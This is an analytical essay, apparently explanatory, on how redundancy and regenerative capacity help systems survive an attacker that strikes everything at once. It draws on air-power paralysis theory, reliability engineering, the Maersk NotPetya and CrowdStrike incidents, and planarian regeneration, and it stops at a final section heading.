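# Redundancy and regenerative capacity as defences against an attacker that strikes everything at once

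## Why decentralized opponents survive attack, and what a total attacker is

A decentralized organization spreads its functions and authority over many units that can act without a centre. Guerrilla movements and terrorist networks often have this form, as do market economies and open societies in a looser sense. Armies and police forces tend to find such opponents hard to destroy. When they kill a commander or shut a workshop, someone else eventually takes command and another workshop opens. The same attacks might defeat an opponent that runs everything from one headquarters.

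Decentralized opponents are usually said to survive attack because they have no single part whose loss is fatal, but their attackers' limits may matter as much. Attackers have nearly always been slow, short of weapons, or ignorant of where many of the targets were. If these limits explain much of the survival, decentralization would be less of an advantage against an attacker that could find everything and hit it at once. This concern now comes up in discussions of advanced AI. Military writers considered it earlier, when American air officers tried to work out how to disable a whole country in a day.

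### Strategic paralysis and the five rings

Strategic paralysis means disabling an opponent by striking what lets it decide and coordinate, without destroying it. Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, contrasts it with two older strategies: annihilation, which destroys the enemy's armed forces, and attrition, which wears them out. Paralysis bypasses those forces. The British officer J. F. C. Fuller, who drew up a plan to send tanks against German headquarters in 1919, wanted the effect of a shot through the head rather than slow bleeding from many small wounds. Hugh Trenchard in Britain and Billy Mitchell in the United States wanted to use aircraft, which could fly over the armies to the "vital centres" behind them.

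Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force, whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, turned this into a targeting scheme. In Schneider and Grinter's 1995 edited collection *Battlefield of the Future*, he argues that every organization has the same five parts, which he draws as concentric rings with the leadership in the middle.

| Ring | In a human body | In a state | In a drug cartel |
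|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, eyes, nerves | Government, communications, security | Leader, communications, security |
| System essentials | Food and oxygen, vital organs | Electricity, oil, food, money | Coca source and its processing |
| Infrastructure | Vessels, bones, muscles | Roads, airfields, factories | Roads, airways, sea lanes |
| Population | Cells | People | Growers, processors, distributors |
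| Fielded forces | White blood cells | Military, police, firemen | Street soldiers |

Warden puts the centre first because only leaders can concede, and because a system whose leaders cannot gather and use information no longer functions as a system. If an attacker cannot reach the leaders, he advises working outward. Each ring also contains five smaller rings, down to the individual soldier, so planners can keep subdividing until they find a particular target. His table also has a column for an electric company, which places repairmen in the outermost ring, an odd choice given how much of his argument depends on defeating repair.

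The other half of the theory is timing. Parallel attack strikes many key targets at nearly the same time, while serial attack strikes them one after another. Warden writes that between serial blows a defender can disperse, strengthen the places likely to be hit next, send every repair crew to the one or two damaged sites, and counterattack. Parallel attack leaves no time for these responses. He estimates that a state has a few hundred vital targets, with perhaps ten aimpoints each, and that most of these targets are hard to repair and have few backups. On those figures, the attacker needs a few thousand accurate hits.

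Warden cites Iraq as proof. Its government had spent heavily on protection and redundancy, which he thinks would have worked against the serial attack it had good reason to expect. Instead, phone service dropped, lights went out and air defence centres lost control of their subordinate units almost immediately. Warden writes that the attack hit over a hundred key targets within minutes. *Firing for Effects*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives lower figures of more than 50 in the first 90 minutes and 152 in the first day. Even that was much faster than in the Second World War, when the bombing campaign against Germany's ball-bearing and aircraft industries took seven months and the one against its oil took six.

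### An opponent without a centre

Critics of strategic paralysis have mostly replied that there may be no centre to hit. *Paralysis in Peer Conflict* (Venable, 2020) recounts that the Royal Air Force officer John Slessor thought between the wars that an enemy probably had no "single" centre whose paralysis would be decisive, with London a possible exception. Small Wars Journal's *The Rise and Decline of Strategic Paralysis* (2011) argues that neither an army nor a nation has a brain, so a strategy that treats them as if they did rests on a metaphor. Some strategists still look for a centre. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Volume 10, Issue 4* (2026), Antulio Echevarria identifies a "center of gravity" (Clausewitz's term for the hub of an enemy's power) for both Russia and Ukraine.

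The objection is strongest for networks. Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2001), in *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future*, describe opponents that operate in small, dispersed units, often without a central command. They distinguish hub networks, where all messages pass through one node and removing it cuts everyone off, from all-channel networks, where every member can reach every other directly and the loss of any one leaves the rest connected. Arquilla, quoted in *Suggested Readings*, says a terror network has no precise heart or head to target. But in the same piece, a researcher named Carley suggests finding and removing the people whom others most often go to for advice, which implies that a network can have weak points even without a headquarters. John Boyd, the other theorist in Fadok's study, already thought that an enemy had many hubs, whose strength came mainly from their connections,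 and he wanted to attack those connections.

A dispersed opponent can also change during the attack. Colonel Richard Szafranski, answering Warden in Schneider and Grinter, suggests that thousands of satellite receivers half a metre across can replace one dish of three to five metres. Commanders can work from laptops, at home or abroad, and tank production can move into a car factory. If bombers attack the power stations, the defender can switch off all visible power so that the attacker can't tell what it has damaged. Szafranski also argues that the attacker's daily target list takes so long to prepare that the opponent has already changed by the time it is ready.

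Warden answered this criticism by telling Fadok that action and reaction belonged to serial war and imprecise weapons, and that parallel war leaves the enemy no time to react. Fadok thought a war without reaction was possible in theory but hard to imagine in practice. The disagreement is at least as much about speed as about structure, because the critics describe what an opponent will do if it has time to respond, and Warden proposes to deny it that time.

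An opponent's structure may matter even when the attack is fast. Smith (1998), in *Parallel Attack and the Enemy's Decision Making Process*, used methods from parallel computing to examine how well different ways of making national decisions would hold up as communications failed. In the models, parallel attack badly disrupted some of them and left others relatively intact. Smith points out that many people decide in parallel whether to fight on or give in, and that even primitive communications are sometimes enough to connect them. This argument rests on models and has not been tested in a war.

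### Four limits on ordinary attackers

Four things about ordinary attackers give such opponents their chance to recover.

Attackers have incomplete knowledge of their enemy. Even *Firing for Effects*, an enthusiastic account of parallel attack, concedes that "intelligence about the enemy never will be total". Attackers also misjudge the damage they have done. In February 1991 an intelligence report told the coalition's planners that they had missed their objective against Iraqi electricity because some targets had not suffered the specified damage, but Baghdad's electricity system had stopped working. Dispersal makes the problem worse, because the units the attacker does not know about are the ones that can rebuild.

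Real attackers have too few weapons to strike everything at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the coalition did not have enough F-117 stealth aircraft to destroy every node of Iraq's air defence system simultaneously, so planners settled for disabling some nodes for the periods that mattered. Iraq is also a small country, which Szafranski illustrates by laying its outline over a map of China. He estimates that doing the same to a large state might cost as much as preparing for nuclear war, which took the United States trillions of dollars over decades.

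Military attacks are slow. German forces encircled and destroyed vast Soviet armies in 1941, but Small Wars Journal describes how more kept emerging from the depths of Russia. The Soviet Union was extremely centralized, so decentralization cannot explain its recovery, which depended on people and territory the Germans had not yet reached. Fuller's hopes for moral shock faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Venable observes that the shock of a new weapon rarely lasts, because the enemy develops countermeasures.

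Attackers also tend to stop, because a government usually goes to war for some concession and has no reason to continue once it gets the concession or decides it isn't worth the fighting. Warden, in Schneider and Grinter, writes that countries are very rarely willing to spend the time and effort that maximal results would require. He also writes that when a state has lost control of its own skies, "only the enemy's compassion or exhaustion can save it". This limit is easy to overlook because it has little to do with capability. An attacker that wanted a treaty would leave survivors even if it had perfect maps and unlimited missiles.

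### The total attacker

A total attacker is the limiting case of an attacker with none of the four limits. It can find and strike every copy of a target in less than the regrowth time, which is how long it takes to restore the lost function from whatever survives. Carl von Clausewitz, whom Szafranski quotes, considered something close to this in the nineteenth century. He reasoned that if a combatant could use all its means simultaneously, war would shrink to a single decisive act or a set of simultaneous ones, and "no omission could ever be rectified". The American nuclear war plan, the SIOP, was probably the nearest anyone came to planning such a war. Szafranski treats it as the forerunner of parallel attack because it assigned weapons to Soviet leadership, nuclear forces, industry and other military targets together, and aimed to rule out almost any recovery.

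Whether strikes are effectively simultaneous depends on how much the defender can rebuild or replace in the gaps between them. Szafranski objected that the coalition's 1991 campaign against Iraq was only a fast serial war, because it attacked the air defences first and the rest afterwards, but he granted that enough compression can have the effect of simultaneity. An hour's delay between strikes makes little difference if a destroyed telephone exchange takes a month to rebuild, but it is a long time if a deputy can take over in ten minutes. The same attacker can therefore be total, or nearly so, against a country's power grid and far too slow against its village councils.

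Real attackers fit this description to varying degrees. In the 1990s the US Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, forecast in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deep Strike* that his service might soon be able to engage 1,500 targets within the first hour of a war. That is about forty times the opening rate against Iraq, and several times Warden's estimate of the number of vital targets in a state. But the forecast is about weapons and speed, and doesn't cover when the attacker would stop. The capability it describes also would not help much against targets that nobody had found.

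An attacker can also win without being total. Germany was not a total attacker when it defeated France in 1940, and Small Wars Journal acknowledges that paralysis can work, at least superficially, against a brittle regime such as Saddam Hussein's in 2003. The limiting case of a total attacker matters for opponents that would otherwise recover.

### Three different aims

The targets an attacker must hit depend on its goal, and discussions of "defeating" a society often conflate killing everyone, destroying its institutions, and ending organized resistance.

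An opponent's members, institutions, ability to operate and resistance can easily fail separately. Warden imagines a drug cartel whose suppliers and pushers stop hearing from headquarters. Their money dries up, nobody protects them from competitors, and they drift off to other cartels or other work. The cartel can no longer sell its drugs, but nearly all its members are unharmed. Resistance can also outlive the institutions that first organized it. After Germany broke the main French armies in the Franco-Prussian War, the French did not accept that they had lost. In Iraq, the regime collapsed in 2003 and an insurgency followed. Resistance can also end while the institutions survive, as when a government decides that fighting on isn't worth the losses and gives in. Warden preferred that outcome, or paralysis, to outright destruction, which he set aside as rare, difficult and morally fraught.

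An attacker that means to kill everyone has to target every living person. One that means to destroy institutions has to target offices, records and the people who know how to run the institutions, and perhaps the people who could learn. Ending organized resistance may take much less, since the attacker only has to stop people from acting together, but it then has to keep them from starting again. An attacker might therefore be close to total for one purpose and far from it for another.

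A target can survive an attack in two ways. Redundancy means having more working copies of a part than the whole needs, so that losing some does not stop it. A spare key lets its owner into the house at once, but not if a thief has taken every copy. Regenerative capacity is the ability of what survives to make new parts, leaders or institutions to replace those lost. A locksmith can make a new key even when every old one is gone, but this takes longer and works only if the thief has not harmed the locksmith.

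## Redundancy as resilience from spare copies

Engineers call a redundant system "k-of-n" if it has n copies and needs at least k of them working, which leaves n − k spares. Copies of a house key form a 1-of-n system because any one of them opens the door. A company that runs five servers and needs three to carry its traffic has a 3-of-5 system.

The same number of copies gives much better protection when k is small. Suppose each of the five servers has a 10% chance of failing in some period, and that they fail independently. The chance that the system works is the sum of C(n, i)(1 − p)ⁱpⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n, where p is the chance that one copy fails and C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i survivors. If the company needs three of the five servers, this comes to 99.1%, so the system fails a little less than once in a hundred periods. If one server could carry all the traffic, the system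 would fail only once in 100,000 periods. An attacker has to destroy n − k + 1 copies to stop the system, which means three servers when the company needs three, and all five when it needs one.

When one copy is enough, and each of n copies fails independently with probability p, the chance of losing them all is p to the power n. Three backups that each fail with probability 1% all fail together one time in a million, and a fourth makes it one in a hundred million. Here p is the chance that a copy fails in the time it takes to replace a lost one. If the owner of a broken backup disk can buy another tomorrow, the others only have to last until then.

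Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Two backup disks in the same building don't meet this condition, since one fire can burn both.

### Shared failures and the beta-factor

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that disables several supposedly independent copies together. It is a major concern for nuclear engineers because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators, which often share a manufacturer, a design or a maintenance crew. Their simplest way of calculating its probability is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction β of each copy's failure probability p to causes that disable every copy, and the rest to causes that affect that copy alone. The chance of losing all n copies is then roughly βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

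For backups that each fail with probability 1%, and a β of 5%, the results are:

| Copies | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 5.0 in 10,000 |

With three backups, the shared failures make total loss about 500 times more likely. Adding more backups barely reduces the risk, because the term βp doesn't depend on n. The risk stays at about a twentieth of what it was with one backup, but halving β would halve it.

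The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. Later models, which American nuclear risk assessments mostly use, give separate probabilities to two copies failing together, three failing together and so on. With either approach, analysts estimate the shared fraction from records of past failures.

Such records are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker will do. Accidents expose a shared weakness only by chance, but an attacker looks for one, because finding one method that works on every copy usually takes less work than finding a separate method for each. If the attacker has a 20% chance of finding such a method, the owner has at least a 20% chance of losing everything, even if the copies hardly ever fail in ordinary use. The attacker can also wait until all the spares are connected.

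### Copies on different software

One remedy is to choose copies that don't all share the same weakness. Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues (2005), in *Surviving Internet Catastrophes*, worked out how to do this for computer backups after a run of fast-spreading worms, one of which had scanned most of the internet's addresses in under ten minutes. They described each machine by its attributes, which are its operating system and the network services it runs. Someone who wants to protect data then looks for a small set of machines with no attribute common to all of them. A worm that exploits one attribute will leave at least one machine in the set unharmed.

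A Windows machine and a Unix machine with different web servers and different browsers make such a set. Three machines can also form one, even if every pair has something in common. The paper's example has one Unix machine and two Windows machines, and every program on the Unix machine is missing from at least one of the Windows machines.

To test whether real networks are varied enough, they used a survey of 2,963 computers at the University of California, San Diego, 54% of which ran Windows. In simulations, sets of five machines picked at random included at least one machine that lacked a given attribute for 97.7% of the average machine's attributes. Sets picked for their differences raised this to 99.97% with about half as many machines, an average of 2.56 including the one that held the original data.

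The method relied heavily on unusual machines. In one run, a single computer belonged to 284 sets because so many others needed a machine unlike themselves. Capping each machine at about three sets reduced coverage very little. A university probably has more varied software than a company does, so the same search might work less well in a corporate network.

A more capable attacker exploits several weaknesses at once. Junqueira and colleagues needed about five machines per set to survive the exploitation of any two. Surviving more takes larger sets, and eventually there aren't enough different systems to fill them. A worm able to infect the four most common operating systems in the survey could have reached 84% of the machines. The researchers expected such a worm to bring down the internet and conceded that their method could not deal with it.

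### Different parts that do the same job

Biologists call this sort of variety degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples from across biology in a 2001 review, including the genetic code, in which several different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. *Degeneracy*, a later paper on robustness in biological systems, contrasts this with redundancy of identical parts, such as the many pacemaker cells that all generate the same heartbeat. Identical parts help when one of them wears out or when demand for their output rises, but not against something that harms all parts of that design.

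*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, which is about the immune system, compares a twin-engine boat with one that has sails and oars. Contaminated fuel stops both engines, but no single fault of that kind disables both sails and oars. However, degenerate parts usually overlap only partly in what they can do, so the substitute may do the job badly, as oars do because they are slow. The different parts can also depend on something they have in common, as sails and oars both depend on the hull.

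In the beta-factor model, degeneracy lowers β, while ordinary redundancy raises n. Degeneracy tends to cost more because someone has to maintain two designs and train people on both. Organizations that standardize their equipment to save money often raise β without intending to.

### Decoys and protection

A defender can also make the copies harder to find or destroy. Levitin and Hausken (2009), in *Redundancy vs. Protection vs. False Targets for Systems Under Attack*, consider a system of identical elements whose combined output must meet some demand, much like a k-of-n system. The defender can add genuine elements, protect the existing ones, or put up false targets that the attacker may mistake for real ones. Their companion paper, *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, notes that redundancy and protection also help against natural disasters, while false targets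 help only against an enemy who chooses where to strike.

Suppose a defender has three real command posts and 27 convincing decoys, and the attacker has ten missiles that never miss. The attacker has about a 3% chance of hitting all three real posts, but without the decoys it could be certain of hitting them. The decoys work because the attacker has too few missiles and doesn't know which targets are real, two ordinary limits that a total attacker doesn't have. With 30 missiles, the attacker could hit every target.

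Levitin and Hausken (2011) point out that decoys take much less effort to destroy than genuine targets. In many cases the attacker does better by striking twice, first lightly to destroy as many decoys as possible, then more heavily at what remains. But this takes longer, and the defender can use the time between attacks to move or rebuild.

### When spares make things worse

Adding spare copies may also make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this might make the facilities less secure. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways this could happen. An added part can introduce a fault that brings down the others, which Sagan calls common-mode error. People may shirk when they know others are on duty. And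 managers who believe the extra guards have made a site safer may overcompensate by taking more risks.

Common-mode error is the easiest of these to quantify, because any guard might help the thieves. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to, the chance that at least one is willing is 1% in a force of ten and about 5% in a force of fifty. The fiftieth guard adds little to the force's ability to fight off an assault but adds as much insider risk as the first, so beyond some number, more guards make theft more likely.

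The argument does not apply to all spares, because the danger comes from what a spare can do to everything else. A guard with a key to the vault can open it, while a spare disk in a drawer can do nothing to the other disks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Managers can also change the rules of access. If opening the vault takes two guards acting together, thieves need two accomplices, and a force of fifty includes that many only about once in 800 cases, as long as the accomplices didn't join as a group. The remaining practical question is how many guards are enough, as in the title of Bunn's (2004) commentary on Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*.

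Computer networks have many spares that a single attack can reach. Administrators often connect the copies so that each can update or repair the others, and an attack can spread through the same connections.

### Maersk and NotPetya, June 2017

The Danish company Maersk managed 76 ports and about 800 ships in 2017, nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Its computer network depended on roughly 150 domain controllers, servers that map the network and determine which users may use which systems. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that Maersk had set up the controllers so that if one failed, the others could restore it, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once.

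NotPetya was malware that hackers, believed to belong to Russian military intelligence, aimed at companies doing business in Ukraine. They hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program that Maersk used in its Odessa office. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives the timeline. The Odessa server received the infected update on 22 June. An administrator logged in on 26 June, which exposed their credentials to the malware. NotPetya became active on 27 June, spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, and encrypted the infected machines within about an hour. It displayed a ransom note, but paying would have been useless because the attackers could not restore the data.

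NotPetya could spread in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already patched but many companies had not. It also read passwords from a computer's memory and used them to log in elsewhere, so it could infect even a patched machine that accepted the same administrator's password. Maersk's machines shared both weaknesses and a network with few internal barriers. The IT staff had planned and budgeted a security redesign, but according to Steinberg and colleagues, it never went ahead because it did not count towards the executives' bonuses.

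Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, but the malware had spread in seven minutes. They then found backups of most individual servers, but could not easily use them without a domain controller. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the following year, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that the malware was designed to destroy online backups. "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with," he said.

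After calling hundreds of local IT staff around the world, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office during the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Powell also attributes the controller's survival to a power cut, but he says the machine was in Lagos and the flight went to Copenhagen. He joined the company after the attack, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion.

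Sources also differ on the damage, recovery time and cost. Steinberg and colleagues write that Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days but took nearly two months to recover fully. Idaho National Laboratory puts the damage at 49,000 computers and 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers, and says global applications were back after thirteen days. Cost estimates range from $250 million to $350 million. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Maersk had the undamaged directory within three days, but Powell says that restoring it took nine days and that a company should aim for one.

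The independence assumption would have been badly wrong here. The controllers were reliable machines, but even if each had had a 50% chance of failing that day, independently of the rest, the odds against losing at least 149 of the 150 would have been about 10⁴³ to one. One survived because it was offline while the other 149 were online, not because there were so many of them.

Systems built differently did much better. Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and storage network escaped infection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, which is why there were backups to restore. Employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and kept records on paper. These were poor substitutes, and 17 ports were in serious trouble for days. Still, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, estimated that the company lost only 20% of its shipping volume during the outage, which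 suggests that a shipping company can do much of its work by phone and on paper, at least for a week or two.

MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government on security, recommends that backups be "multiple, diverse, protected". Maersk's domain controllers were multiple but not diverse or protected. The company got its network back because people could rebuild it from the one controller that survived, which is a different kind of resilience from having spares.

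### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

A common-cause failure of this size can happen without an attacker. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty routine update containing descriptions of malware. The Windows machines that received it began crashing to a blue error screen, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* describes.

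Counting every copy of a system overstates its redundancy, because only copies that can take over the particular job are useful as spares. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) cites Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected machines, which means more than 99% of the world's Windows computers were unaffected. But CrowdStrike's customers were disproportionately large organizations running critical services, and a working laptop in someone's home can't replace an airport's check-in system. A firm with a standby server was likely to have CrowdStrike's Falcon software on that one as well.

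It is also an example of Sagan's common-mode error, because a part that companies had added for safety brought everything down. The part's maker could change it on millions of machines at once, which helps when a new threat appears but is dangerous if the change is wrong.

The fault left the hardware and most of the data intact, so the machines could be repaired, whereas an attacker with the same access could have erased the disks. Microsoft released a tool that could start a crashed machine from a USB stick, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* lists alternatives for machines that did not accept a USB stick, including wiping the machine and reinstalling its software. CrowdStrike had broken the machines with one update, but technicians often had to fix them one at a time.

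### Which copies count against a total attacker

No number of copies is enough against an attacker that can find and reach them all. Extra copies do help against an attacker that occasionally misses a copy. If it has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, at least one of 150 copies survives 78% of the time. But if the attacker finds the copies by the same method, its misses are no longer independent, and an attacker with a full list of the copies may miss none.

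A copy therefore protects against such an attacker only if it is hidden, unreachable or built differently enough that the attacker's weapons don't work on it. Nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines to hide them. The Ghana controller was unreachable, but only by luck and only while the power was out. Building copies differently helps until the attacker has a weapon for each design, as with the worm for four operating systems.

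None of these properties is permanent. Malware cannot reach a backup disk in a safe until somebody plugs it in to update it, but without updates its contents go out of date. Owners can reduce the danger by keeping several disks and connecting only one at a time, but malware that stays dormant for longer than a full rotation will infect them all.

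## Regenerative capacity as resilience from making replacements

Regenerative capacity depends on regrowth sources, which are the surviving people, facilities and records that can supply replacements for what an attack has destroyed. Maersk's domain controller in Ghana was one such source.

A regrowth source can't do much alone. If a thief has taken every key to a house, the owner needs five things to get a new one:

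- a surviving regrowth source, here a locksmith with a key-cutting machine
- instructions, such as the key's code number, or the lock itself, from which the locksmith can work out the shape
- materials, in this case a blank key
- time, because the owner has to manage without a key until the locksmith has finished
- freedom from interference, since a thief who comes back every evening can take the new key too

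Regrowth stops if any one of these is missing, however plentiful the others are. Ten locksmiths with a box of blanks can't make a key if nobody knows the code and the thief took the lock as well. Maersk was in a similar position until it found the intact controller. Even when nothing is missing, regrowth can be too slow, as it would be for a locked-out owner who has left a pan on the stove.

Interference can stop regrowth even when every stored copy is intact. Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow* describes this happening at a seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war. The cold store still worked, but staff could not use the surrounding land to grow fresh seed.

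Sometimes too few members of a population survive for it to regrow. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, describes how heavy fishing in the Great Lakes continued until the sturgeon, herring and whitefish populations suddenly collapsed. Fishing then eased, but none of the populations showed any sign of returning to its earlier numbers. Sturgeon grow slowly and mature late, so they may have needed more time. But Holling also argues that a population can have a minimum density, below which the survivors reproduce too little and die out even if nothing else harms them.

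Insect pests have proved much harder to wipe out than lake fish, which Holling attributes to variable surroundings and dispersal. When the insects in one field die, others from elsewhere resettle it. Experimenters saw a similar effect when they kept predatory mites and their mite prey in an enclosure. Both populations fluctuated more and more widely when the animals could move freely. When the experimenters added barriers that slowed movement between parts of the enclosure, both populations persisted, because mites from one part could recolonize another after a local extinction. Someone trying to exterminate such a population has to clear every patch before animals from any of them can resettle the rest.

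### Repair, robustness and adaptation

Several other kinds of resilience can look like regeneration because they also keep a system working or get it working again. Suppose an epidemic threatens medical care in a small town.

| Kind of resilience | How the town keeps or regains its medical care |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The doctor has had the vaccine and stays well |
| Redundancy | The doctor dies and a second doctor takes over the patients |
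| Repair | The doctor falls ill, recovers and goes back to work |
| Adaptation | The doctor dies, and the nurses and pharmacist treat whatever they can |
| Regeneration | The doctor dies and the town trains a new one |

Repair needs the damaged part, so an attacker can prevent it by destroying the part more thoroughly. This does not prevent regeneration, which starts from something else. Repair and regeneration can overlap. When Maersk's technicians installed fresh software on infected computers, they repaired the machines and regenerated the software. Adaptation changes how people do the job, often for the worse, and can keep a system going until regeneration is complete.

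Holling's own terms don't match these categories. Holling defines resilience as a system's ability to absorb disturbance and persist, and stability as its ability to return to equilibrium quickly and with little fluctuation. The spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada have great resilience and little stability. Between the early 1700s and the time Holling was writing, they went through six outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect that destroys the balsam fir in mature forests. White birch survives an outbreak through robustness, because the budworm doesn't harm it. Fir survives as a species because dense young growth replaces the dead trees, and it then crowds the spruce and birch until the next outbreak. Holling was asking whether the forest persists, so both count as resilience. An attacker would also need to know how the forest persists, since a poison that works on birch does nothing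 to fir seedlings.

The systems engineer David Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, found engineers using "resilience" for at least four things: rebound after trauma, robustness, graceful extensibility, and network architectures that can keep adapting to future surprises. Regeneration and repair are ways to rebound. Redundancy fits best under robustness, because a system with enough spares carries on as if nothing had happened.

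Graceful extensibility, which is close to what the table calls adaptation, is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its normal limits. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* gives the example of emergency departments reorganizing after a mass casualty event. Woods also describes a failure called decompensation, in which an organization uses up its ability to respond because it adapts too slowly to keep up with events. A system with excellent regenerative capacity can fail this way if it needs a year to make replacements and loses parts every week.

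The fourth concept, continued adaptability, concerns what happens after recovery. A town that replaces its doctor by sending its only teacher away to train as one has regenerated once but may not be able to do it again. To stay regenerative, a system has to replenish its regrowth sources as well as its working parts.

Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that resilience is what a system will be able to do when conditions change, not something it has. This makes regenerative capacity harder to measure than redundancy. An owner can count spare keys, but the only good way to find out whether a company can rebuild its network is to have it try. Some operators of critical digital infrastructure come close to this by using small failures, even at busy times, to learn which skills and tools they would need in a large one.

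### Two tests

To tell redundancy from regenerative capacity, it helps to ask whether the function returns at once or only after a delay, and whether one survivor would be enough.

| | One survivor is enough | Several survivors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function continues or returns at once | House keys | Five servers, three of which must work to carry the traffic |
| Function returns after a delay | A lock whose code one locksmith knows | Fish that need a minimum density to breed |

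The question about delay usually separates redundancy, in the top row, from regeneration, in the bottom row, but some systems end up in the wrong row. A standby generator may take ten minutes to start, but it is still a spare because nobody has to build it. The question about survivors shows how thorough an attacker has to be, and the answer for the same system often changes after a delay. One surviving server out of five can't carry a company's traffic today, but if it holds a full copy of the software, it may be all the company needs to set up four more next week.

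### Flatworms without stem cells

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small fragment. They rely on stem cells called neoblasts, which also replace ageing cells in uninjured animals. In the best-studied species, neoblasts make up as much as a third of all cells and are the only adult cells known to divide, according to *Articulating the "stem cell niche" paradigm* (2022).

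In 2011 a team of biologists tested whether a single neoblast could make every kind of cell or whether regeneration took several specialized kinds working together. They used radiation, which kills dividing cells. A dose of 1,750 rads eliminated every neoblast in 78% of the worms they examined. In the rest, a few isolated neoblasts survived and multiplied, typically reaching three to ten cells after a week and hundreds after 14 to 18 days. The team then checked individual colonies for two kinds of newly made cell at a time, such as nerve and gut, and found both kinds in 20 of 22.

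The biologists compared the number of colonies left at each dose with the share of worms that recovered, and estimated that as few as three to five surviving neoblasts could restore regeneration to an entire animal. To learn whether one could do it, they needed worms that had none, so they gave worms 6,000 rads, which kills all the neoblasts. After two weeks lesions appeared at the tip of the head, the tissue died back towards the tail, and within about six weeks all 78 worms died.

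The team injected a single cell from a healthy donor into each of 130 other worms that had received a lethal dose. Seven worms lived past seven weeks, regrew the tissue they had lost and were feeding again by the eighth week. The team cut up three of these and raised a new strain from each. Genetic tests showed that all three strains had the donor's DNA instead of the host's, so in each worm the descendants of one transplanted cell had replaced the whole body.

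Only seven of the 130 worms recovered, about 5%, but many of the injections had probably failed to deliver a neoblast. When the team examined 60 worms immediately after injection, 20 contained one neoblast and 40 had none. If the proportion was similar among the 130, about 43 worms received a neoblast and roughly one in six of those recovered. A single surviving neoblast is therefore sometimes enough, but a worm with several is much more likely to recover.

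A transplanted cell also needs time to multiply before the host dies, so the biologists chose hosts from a strain that lives longer after irradiation. In a strain that died sooner, the same cell might have failed even if it had everything else it needed.

Other biologists have since questioned whether the neoblasts that can make every cell type are a distinct group with their own genes, as *Microtubule-associated protein 1B is implicated in stem cell commitment* (2022) notes. If they aren't a distinct group, more of a worm's neoblasts may have this ability than the 2011 team supposed, though the transplants would still show that one cell can be enough.

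An attacker can therefore target regenerative capacity directly. Cutting a planarian into pieces destroys most of its organs, but the pieces may grow into several planarians. Radiation takes away the worm's ability to replace anything, so it dies, although its body stays in one piece for about two weeks.

Sources of regrowth, like any other part, may or may not be redundant. A planarian has many neoblasts, spread from head to tail, and can still regenerate after losing nearly all of them. But all neoblasts divide, and radiation kills dividing cells, so this one kind of attack can eliminate them all. The worm also has nothing that can replace them. The 2011 team found no dividing cells outside the surviving colonies, and neither wounding nor feeding the irradiated worms produced new neoblasts.

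### A list of successors and a school for officers

A government that expects attacks on its leaders may name successors in advance, as Iran's has done. A list of five successors for one post is a form of redundancy. The next person can take over within minutes because nobody has to choose or train a replacement. But the list can run out, and an attacker who obtains it knows whom to kill.

If an attack kills all of a country's officers, a school that trains officers is of little immediate use, but it can supply hundreds of replacements within a few years. It needs instructors, textbooks, and recruits to do this, and it must not be bombed during those years. Governments may be tempted to neglect this kind of resilience. Bryant (2015), in *Resiliency in Future Cyber Combat*, observes that training in specific tools brings immediate benefits while education takes longer, and that organizations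 short of money often cut education first because its benefits are hard to measure.

The list becomes partly regenerative if each new leader has to name five more successors on taking office. It then refills as long as someone on it lives long enough to write down the names, and regrowth takes minutes or hours instead of years. However, naming a successor doesn't teach that person to command an army, so a government that kept refilling its list would eventually run out of people who could do the job and would need the school to train more.

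### The seed bank that moved from Aleppo

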